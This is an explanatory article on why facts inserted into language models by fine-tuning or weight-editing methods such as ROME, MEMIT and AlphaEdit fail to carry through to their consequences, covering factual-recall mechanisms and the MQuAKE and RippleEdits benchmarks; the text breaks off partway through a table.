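# Why facts inserted by fine-tuning or model editing fail to propagate to their consequences

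## Inserted facts and the consequences a model should draw from them

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and they learn many facts in the process. For example, a GPT model will reliably continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Some of these facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Because retraining a model from scratch is expensive, researchers add or replace facts in an already trained model through fine-tuning or knowledge editing. Fine-tuning continues the training on new text. Knowledge editing makes a small, targeted change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An inserted fact is one added or changed by either method.

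Models can usually recall an inserted fact directly, stating it when a question asks for it in the trained wording or a paraphrase. They have more trouble with propagation, which means also changing their answers about everything that follows from the fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested three popular editing methods on five models and found that they changed the chosen fact effectively but did poorly on most of the other facts that should change with it.

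### One edit and what follows from it

A false fact makes a good test case because no model is likely to have learned it from ordinary text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a small set of the 6 billion weights in GPT-J, an open model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They distinguished saying such a fact from knowing it. A model that knows it should also treat a visit to the tower as a trip to Rome, and should not move every other tourist attraction there. The second requirement, that unrelated facts stay the same, is called locality.

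Several consequences of the edit come up again and again in experiments:

- The tower now stands in Italy, because whatever is in a city is in that city's country.
- It stands in Rome under its other names too, so a question about "la dame de fer" should get the same answer.
- Asked which famous iron tower a visitor can climb in Rome, the model should name the Eiffel Tower, although the inserted sentence ran the other way.
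- A question that reaches the tower only by description, such as one about the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair, should also end in Rome.

The rater instructions in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) use the same edit, and their example of a consistent passage puts the tower in "Rome, Italy" and calls it a symbol of Italian culture.

The question about the World's Fair has no clear answer. The fair took place in Paris, and the edit does not specify whether the fair moved along with the tower or somebody shipped the tower to Italy afterwards. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this problem is common. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both may be American, both Canadian, or neither, and no accepted theory determines which the model should infer. An edit such as "The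 Space Needle is in London" also lacks a source and any surrounding conversation, which people use to work out what a surprising claim means. What counts as a rational conclusion depends on the model's beliefs before the edit, which editing studies had not examined.

This objection limits what a benchmark can fairly test, but it does not explain the failure away. Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same data to calculate the exact probability of every related fact after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently diverged from these. The setting was a small, simplified artificial world, but the edits generalized poorly even though the right answers were fully determinate.

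*But is it really in Rome?*, an informal investigation on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the failure in the running example using the edit of Meng and colleagues, mostly on GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model. Prompts containing the words "Eiffel Tower" produced text about Rome. A prompt about Rome that didn't name the tower led to the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still placed the tower there. After a similar edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, a prompt that identified her by one of her films still produced French. An edit to the origin of "cheese" had no effect on "fromage", though it sometimes altered "cheddar" or "gouda". One person tried these few prompts and warned that the results changed with the wording.

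### The two places of an edited fact

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. An edit replaces $(s, r, o)$ with $(s, r, o^*)$, for example (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) with (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of other triples that the model must add, change or delete to be consistent with the edit.

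Two-hop questions, which need two facts, make up a large part of the tests. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first fact is that the singer is Stevie Wonder, and the second is that his mother is Lula. Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity. A model may write out the intermediate step before it answers (chain of thought), or it may have to combine the facts inside the network (latent reasoning).

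An inserted fact can be either hop of a two-hop question. Suppose the inserted fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It is the first hop when the question asks which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Rome is then the bridge, and the answer, the Tiber, comes from an older fact that the model could already state. The inserted fact is the second hop when the question asks for the city of the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built. An older fact then identifies the tower, which is the bridge, and the answer is Rome, the word the model learned to produce. Cohen and colleagues test both cases, calling the first Compositionality I and the second Compositionality II.

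The question about Eiffel's company seems the easier of the two, because its answer is a word that the insertion has already made the model more likely to produce. Whether it is easier in practice depends on how the network retrieves facts.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 28 in GPT-J, 48 in GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

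$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

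Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the full name is first available at "Tower", and the words after it, including the relation, can't affect the computation there. The network must therefore look up any facts about the tower at that position without information about which fact is needed.

Researchers study these vectors with three main methods. One is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run and measures the change in the output. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's vectors, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then kept the noise but restored one clean hidden state at a time. Restoring only the state of the subject's last token at layer 15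 recovered 8.7 points. Because patching intervenes in the computation, it can show that a state affects the answer, which inspection alone cannot.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, such as which country an entity belongs to. It can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it, a weakness that Meng and colleagues also point out. A course chapter from the Bau Lab, David Bau's research group, adds that every probe needs a set of labels chosen in advance.

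The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the conversion that the model normally applies only after its last layer. This gives a rough reading of which words the state makes most likely at that point. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may take a different form from one layer to the next, which makes even its successes hard to interpret.

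### The usual account of factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used such tools to trace single facts through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly. Their step-by-step account is now the usual starting point for explaining why edits fail.

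First, the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues read the state for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top words included Marvel, Stark and armor. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt. Then, in the upper layers, attention at the last position extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's state, and that attribute becomes the answer. For the Eiffel Tower, the early layers would add Paris, France, iron and many other attributes to the state at "Tower", and attention would extract Paris if the prompt were about the tower's city.

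Geva and colleagues tested the steps by disabling parts of the network. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject tokens, over a window of middle-to-upper layers, cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens cut it by 35 to 45%, with the peak at earlier layers, so they inferred that the relation arrives before the subject. To find the source of the enrichment, they switched off updates to the subject's last token in ten consecutive layers. Without the early MLP updates, the share of subject-related words among the top 50 fell by about 88%; without the attention updates, it fell by less than 30%. For the final step, they checked which component's update already had the answer as its top word. Attention did so in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, and MLP layers did so for 31.3%. In the subject's hidden state,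 the answer ranked about 1,000th on average just before attention extracted it, so the extraction involves more than copying.

Some of this evidence relies on the vocabulary reading, which Geva and colleagues call an approximation that is least reliable in early layers. Blocking attention at some layers also cannot stop information that already moved between positions in earlier layers.

The account may not hold for every model family either. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models. The GPT and LLaMA results matched this early-MLP account, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into a Qwen one, early attention layers contributed more than MLP layers. The main results cover only 100 facts and models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the tests did not all agree. Restoring early attention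 in the Qwen models had a large effect, while severing it had hardly any. The researchers attributed this discrepancy to a severing method too weak to suppress attention, and a stronger method supported the attention result.

### What the account implies for two-hop questions

On this account, an inserted fact seems hard to use at either step of a two-step question. When the question names the Eiffel Tower and asks for the river, the early layers can load "Rome" at the token "Tower" much as they do for a direct question. But "Rome" was never an input token, so a later layer has to look up the river from a hidden representation of the city. When the question only describes the tower, the layers that respond to the tokens "Eiffel Tower" have no such tokens to respond to, and a representation of the tower forms only partway through the network, if at all.

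Yang and colleagues measured how often ordinary models manage such a relay with facts learned in their original training, using 45,595 two-hop prompts on LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Rewording a prompt so that it described the bridge entity raised the internal signal for that entity in about 70% of cases. In about 60%, strengthening the signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named the bridge entity. Both happened together in about 40%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but hardly any better on the second. For some types of question the full pathway was at work in over 80% of prompts, so the ability exists but varies by type of question. Yang and colleagues also pointed out that if a model recalls a compound fact directly instead of inferring it, changing the underlying facts will never change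 the compound one.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tested a model on facts that had never served as the second hop of a two-hop question during training. The model consistently failed on questions that needed those facts in the second hop, but it could use them in the first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same asymmetry and proposes that it arises from a difference between layers. The lower layers form a sound representation of the bridge entity even from a fact that appeared in training only on its own. For such a fact, the upper layers have learned only a direct mapping to the answer, which fails when the input is a hidden representation of the bridge.

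Findings on the first hop conflict. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), models without chain of thought failed whenever training had systematically left out a component of either hop, and succeeded only when the held-out questions were new combinations of parts already seen in the right places. The second-hop result is more worrying for inserted facts, because insertion normally presents a fact as a single statement. However, adding one fact to an already trained model differs from training on thousands of controlled facts, so applying these results to insertion is an inference.

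### How a new fact enters the weights

Full fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and adjusts all of them in many small steps to make the new text more probable. If the text says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, training makes the model more likely to produce "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The objective doesn't cover what the model says about Italy, the Tiber or Gustave Eiffel. Many different changes to the weights would make the new text more probable, and some of them would change little in the model's output beyond the trained sentence.

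Many experimenters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, an $r$ of one or two sufficed where the full dimension was 12,288, and the trainable weights could amount to as little as 0.01% of the total. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP layers frozen. Others may adapt different layers, and the choice matters for inserted facts because, if early MLP layers do most of the enrichment, an adapter confined to attention has to store the new fact somewhere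 else.

Direct editing replaces many training steps with a calculated change to chosen weights. Researchers decide which layer holds the fact, often using patching, and alter the weights there so that the subject's hidden state retrieves a new object. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, changes a single matrix in one middle MLP layer. They note that these edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" count as two associations, so changing both takes two edits.

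## A fact written by rank-one editing

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the method that made a GPT model locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Meng and colleagues designed it to test a hypothesis about how GPT models store facts, and it changes only one fact at a time. It makes a good first case because a short formula gives the change to the weights, and the same formula shows how strongly any other input will trigger the new fact.

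### Choosing the layer and the token

Meng and colleagues chose where to write by causal tracing, their name for the noise-and-restore experiment described earlier. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. If $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the correct object under noise, the indirect effect of a hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is the probability that restoring it recovers:

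$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Large effects appeared at the subject's last token in the middle layers and at the prompt's last token in the final layers. The second is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring an MLP contribution recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for an attention contribution.

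Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers produce information about the subject or only pass it on. They restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern. On this evidence, the middle MLP layers turn a representation of the subject's name into information about the subject.

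Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well, so ROME writes to a single layer. When they tested ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best around the 18th of the 48 layers.

### The MLP as a store of keys and values

An MLP layer applies two matrices in turn:

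$$m = W\,k, \qquad k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a + h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the token's hidden state from the layer below, and $a$ is what attention added to it. The function $\gamma$ rescales their sum, $W_{fc}$ is the first matrix, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry. The result, $k$, is the key. The second matrix, $W$, multiplies the key to give $m$, the value that the layer adds to the hidden state. For "The Eiffel Tower", the key is the vector $k$ at the token "Tower", and the value is what the layer adds about the tower.

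All the facts in a layer share one matrix $W$. No row or column is specific to the Eiffel Tower, so giving the tower's key a new value requires changing a matrix that also maps every other key to its value.

ROME first computes the key $k_*$ for the subject. Meng and colleagues sampled 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens from the model, put the subject's name after each, and averaged the resulting keys at the name's last token. This average does not depend on the relation. The edited layer therefore adds much the same vector whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect, and later layers must select what is relevant.

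The optimizer then finds the value $v_*$. Holding all weights fixed, it searches for a vector to replace the layer's output at the subject's last token. This vector should make "Rome" probable after the factual prompt, again preceded by random snippets, and leave the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" unchanged, so that the model still identifies it as a tower. Neither condition involves Italy or the Tiber, or requires that later layers can use the vector as a representation of the city of Rome.

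### The rank-one update

The last step changes $W$ so that the key $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$ while the other stored pairs move as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the existing keys and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME minimizes $\|\hat{W}K - V\|$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, and the problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

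- $W$ is the original matrix and $\hat{W}$ the edited one.
- $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value that the editor wants and the value that the layer gives now.
- $C = KK^T$ records which directions the existing keys commonly use. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text, since nobody can list all the keys a model uses.
- $\Lambda$ is the gap divided by a single number, which makes $\hat{W}k_*$ come out as exactly $v_*$.

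The added term is a column vector times a row vector. A matrix of that form has rank one, hence the method's name. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by an arbitrary key $k$ shows what the edit does to every other input:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every input receives the same change, scaled by $\alpha(k)$. The edited key has $\alpha = 1$, and a key with nothing in common with it has $\alpha = 0$.

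### A toy calculation

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose keys have only two components, $C$ is the identity matrix, and the edited key is $k_* = (1, 0)$. Then $\alpha(k)$ is the first component of $k$. Before the edit, the network's total score is 2 for Paris and 0 for Rome, however the prompt refers to the tower. The full edit subtracts 2 from the score for Paris and adds 2 to the score for Rome.

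| Input | Key | Share of the change | Paris | Rome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower" | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | Rome |
| An alias | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Rome |
| A description | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Paris |

An edit to "the Eiffel Tower" may also affect an alias that shares no tokens with it, such as "la dame de fer". If original training taught the early layers to build a similar state for both names, the alias produces a key close to the edited one and receives most of the change. This depends on the pair of names. In the informal tests on GPT-2 described earlier, an edit to "cheese" did not affect "fromage".

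The edit is harder to trigger with a description, such as "the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair". The last token is "Fair", and the key there reflects a phrase about a company and an exhibition. If the network identifies the tower only in a layer after the edited matrix, the model may represent the right tower and still answer "Paris" from its unedited weights.

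The matrix $C$ matters when keys have components in common. Suppose the edited key is $(1, 1)$, a second key is $(1, 0)$, and nearly every key has the first component. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the second key would receive half of the change. If $C$ instead has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, because the first direction is heavily used, the share falls to $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. ROME thus protects other facts by giving little weight to the components that the edited key shares with most keys. But a related name or a vague description of the edited subject may resemble the edited key mainly in those components, and the edit is then weakened where it ought to apply.

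### What ROME achieved

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. On 7,500 records in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one for every original prompt and 96.4% of the rephrased ones. The old object remained more probable for 75.4% of the prompts about similar subjects, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted every fact, but the old object remained more probable for only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

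These scores compare two probabilities, so a success doesn't mean that the new object was the model's top answer. The rephrased prompts also change only the words around the subject's name, which leaves the key almost the same. The 96.4% score therefore provides little evidence about aliases and none about descriptions.

The edited model did generate some consequences of the new fact when the prompt named the subject. After the edit "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that such text consists of plausible guesses with no basis in evidence.

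In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues tested how the inserted vector reaches the answer. They removed connections between the components of GPT-2 models one at a time and kept those that mattered for a given fact. After a ROME edit, the new information entered mainly at the edited layer, and attention heads in later layers carried it from the subject to the last token. Geva and colleagues found that models recall ordinary facts by the same route; the edit substitutes a new value at one point along it. In the GPT-2 experiments, fine-tuning instead integrated the new token into the model directly, and that token then dominated later predictions.

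### Many edits at once, and protection for other facts

Applying ROME thousands of times in a row damages the model. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts together and spreads each one over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because smaller changes to each matrix do less harm. MEMIT first finds the hidden state at layer 8, at the subject's last token, that would make the model give the new answer. It then works upward from layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so all six layers contribute about equally. After each step, MEMIT recomputes the keys of the layers above, because the edit changes them.

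After MEMIT inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases correctly. With sequential ROME, it answered 21.0% and 19.6% correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. Causal tracing is still used to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated it on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and chose layers 3 to 10 because freezing the MLPs had a much larger effect there than freezing attention. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses MEMIT to represent methods that locate a fact and then edit it.

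MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this compromise with a constraint. They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and computed a projection $P$ that keeps only the directions these keys hardly use. Multiplying any change $\Delta$ by $P$ gives $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and therefore

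$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer returns the same values for all the protected keys as it did before the edit. This holds only approximately, because real keys use every direction a little and Fang and colleagues had to set a cutoff for which directions to count as unused. After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited prompts and MEMIT scored 65.7%. On neighboring subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%. The unedited model scored 89.5% on the neighbors, so even AlphaEdit lost about 22 points there.

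In the toy example, suppose the protected sample includes the description's key, $(0.1, 0.995)$. The projection leaves only the perpendicular direction, $(0.995, -0.1)$, along which the edited key can still retrieve the full change. The alias's share falls from 0.8 to 0.74, and the description's share falls from 0.1 to zero. Such a constraint protects every key in the sample, including any that a consistent edit should have changed.

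### When the edited subject is the unnamed bridge

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran the official AlphaEdit code on Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Shi edited one case at a time and restored the weights after each. The two-hop questions came from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that depend on edited facts. Shi used 300 cases for Qwen2.5 and 100 for each of the other models. The models had to answer without chain of thought.

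When Shi edited only the first hop, so that the question named the edited subject, models edited with AlphaEdit answered 30% to 58% of the questions correctly. When the subject of an edited fact was a bridge entity that the question did not name, they answered 2% to 12% correctly. The edits did almost no harm to other facts that the models had answered correctly before. The models kept 93% to 99% of those with the same relation and a different subject, and 92% to 99% of unrelated ones.

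The scores are very low even though the answer to such a question is the inserted object, the word that the edit trains the model to produce. For AlphaEdit, a question about the city of the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built is harder than one about the river that runs through the Eiffel Tower's city. The key formula predicts this result, because the edit responds to a vector that the model forms when it reads the subject's name, and the first question never contains that name.

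Shi proposes a rival method, and the settings for the two Qwen models came from another toolkit. But Llama-3 ran with AlphaEdit's released settings and still scored only 0.02 to 0.06 on questions that don't name the edited subject. In the same study, plain fine-tuning scored 0.81 to 0.89 on questions that end in the inserted object, but it kept only 0.26 to 0.42 of the facts about other subjects with the same relation. Some of its advantage may therefore come from making the new word more likely for many subjects, whether or not the model has identified the right one.

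### Does tracing show where to write?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) identified a weak point in the case for where ROME edits. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues instead compared them fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it at nine different layers. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

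Edits to those facts succeeded anyway. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the average edit achieved 99% of the largest possible gain in the new object's probability, and the average was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and edit success there was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

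ROME succeeded at almost every layer except the last, so there was little variance in success for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. They got the same result with paraphrase and neighbor scores, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset, though all the prompts were short English statements and neither model had more than 6 billion weights.

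Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the network accumulates at other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing would then show where the model's representations carry a fact, which differs from where an editor can best change the answer. They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, and edits do work better there.

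If they are right, a successful edit does not show that the new fact replaced the old one where it was originally stored. Paris may remain in layers that the edit did not change. The edit would outweigh it when the prompt names the Eiffel Tower, but a computation that reaches the tower by another route could still use it. Their experiment also does not test which layer is best to edit if the new fact is to carry through to its consequences, since all of their measures concern direct recall and its side effects. Edits to different layers could work equally well for direct recall but differ a great deal on two-hop questions.

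### What an edit does to related entities

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) studies how an edit affects entities it doesn't target. Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three separate rings. Each fact gives the entity one to four steps away from another, clockwise or counterclockwise, in one of the rings. The trained model recalled 94 to 99% of the facts and answered 79 to 94% of held-out questions that combined two relations. In a plot of its hidden states, the entities also lay in a ring.

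They then used ROME to change single facts to false ones, moving the answer one to four steps from its true position. To measure the damage inside the model, they calculated the distance between every pair of entity representations before the edit, collected in a matrix $D_\varnothing$, and again afterward, in $D_*$:

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F}$$

$\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, so $R$ is zero if no distance changes. A shift of one step lowered recall by about 2 points and gave an $R$ of about 1.8. A shift of two steps lowered recall by about 67 points, and shifts of three or four lowered it by 75 or more, with $R$ rising above 27. Recall also fell on rings that the edits had not targeted. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also distorted the representations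 more as the shift grew. Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering.

A milder version of this effect appeared in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose representations of the months form a ring. After 36 MEMIT edits that inserted false answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January, the ring lost its shape. Scores on a general reasoning test fell gradually as the false answers got further from the true ones.

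The losses in the artificial world are far worse than those in Shi's test, where single AlphaEdit edits to much larger models left nearly all other facts intact. A model with two layers and 2,048 tightly related entities has little room to keep keys apart. The 36 edits to Llama 3 all concerned the same twelve months. In the ring world, a single changed fact also contradicts the facts around it, so the model had no consistent set of answers to adopt. Nishi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the distortion causes the loss of accuracy, although the two rose together across edits ($r^2 = 0.905$).

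Before the edit, the model combines relations using the representations of many entities jointly. ROME changes a matrix that helps to produce all of these representations, but it fits only one new value for one key and doesn't recompute the positions of related entities to match. Some of those positions may move when they should have stayed, while the facts that follow from the new fact don't change to agree with it.

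## The failure measured on edited facts: MQuAKE and RippleEdits

Much of the evidence that edited facts fail to propagate comes from two 2023 benchmarks. Each MQuAKE case is a question that depends on a chain of facts, at least one of which has been edited. Each RippleEdits case pairs a single edit with roughly 19 to 27 queries about related facts, some of which should change with the edit and some of which should not.

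### How MQuAKE builds its questions

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE* from chains of two to four Wikidata facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. They dropped any chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not state, so that not knowing a fact would not count as a failure to reason. They then changed one or more facts in each chain, drawing each new object at random from those that fit the relation, and kept a case only if the altered chain led to a different answer. ChatGPT wrote three wordings of each question, naming only the first subject in the chain.

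In one case, the question is which city is home to the headquarters of the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator. Before editing, the answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film and works for Pixar, which has its headquarters there. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The answer should now be Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, a fact that neither edit changed.

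The full set has 9,218 such cases, and Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments on 3,000 of them. A smaller set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases built from real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 copies of Wikidata. When Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as Prime Minister, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" changes too.

### Recall against multi-hop accuracy

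The table gives GPT-J's results on the counterfactual cases, in percent, with the edits for each case made separately. The editor MEND trains a second network to turn the ordinary training gradient for a fact into a change to the weights.

| Method | Inserted facts recalled | Cases with every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
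| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT, the model could state every fact it needed in 91.3% of the cases, but it answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions, even though a correct answer to any one of three wordings was enough. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, MEMIT inserted 95.8% of the facts, and the edited model answered 4.9% of the multi-hop questions. On the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T, ROME and MEMIT both inserted every fact into GPT-J, but the edited models each answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions. The unedited model answered 34.3% of the original versions.

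The unedited model's 40.5% is probably too high a standard for the edited models. Some compound facts, such as the capital of the country where Apple's chief executive is a citizen, may appear nearly whole in training text, so a model could recall them without chaining separate facts. No training text contains the answer to a question about James Watt and *WALL-E*, so part of the drop from 40.5% to 7% may come from losing this direct recall.

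Zhong and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only slightly, but their results look better for two-hop questions than for longer ones. With chain of thought, the ROME-edited model scored 37.3% on two-hop questions, against 39.5% for the unedited model on the original questions. The edited model scored only 10.0% on three-hop questions and 7.7% on four-hop ones, where the unedited model scored 31.1% and 52.4%. With one intermediate step written out, an edited fact seems to be about as usable as an ordinary one, which would be hard to explain if the edit had stored nothing beyond its trained wording. However, almost half of the two-hop cases had edits to both facts, so the final answer in those cases was a word that the editor had just inserted.

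### Corrections to MQuAKE

MQuAKE itself has errors, and they matter most when researchers insert the edits of many cases at once. In an example from *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024), one case makes Peter Green a citizen of Nigeria, and its answer depends on Nigeria's continent. Another case moves Nigeria to North America. A model that has both edits and reasons correctly will give an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong.

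*DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 cases have answers that other cases' edits make wrong. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different group despite the shared surname, reached the same count in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*. They also found that 76% of MQuAKE-T becomes unreliable after 100 edits, but only if researchers also test the unedited cases, which the original protocol did not do. Neither kind of conflict arises when cases are edited one at a time, as in the table above.

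Their audit also found a fault that does affect the table. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, and 2,830 of the roughly 9,200 in the full set, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, a question meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer asks only about Mohler's religion, so no model can be expected to answer the intended question. But even if 31% of the cases in the table were unanswerable and all of ROME's successes fell among the rest, its score would rise only from 7.4% to about 11%, and it would still fail on most of the answerable cases.

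The first group released a repaired 3,000-case subset in September 2024. *CaKE* (2025) reports results on both the old subset and a second version, so two papers that cite "MQuAKE-CF-3k" may have used different questions.

### The six criteria of RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues wanted to test more kinds of consequence than chained questions cover. Their main example gives the musician Prince a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

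| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the meaning of the relation | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact as the first hop | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
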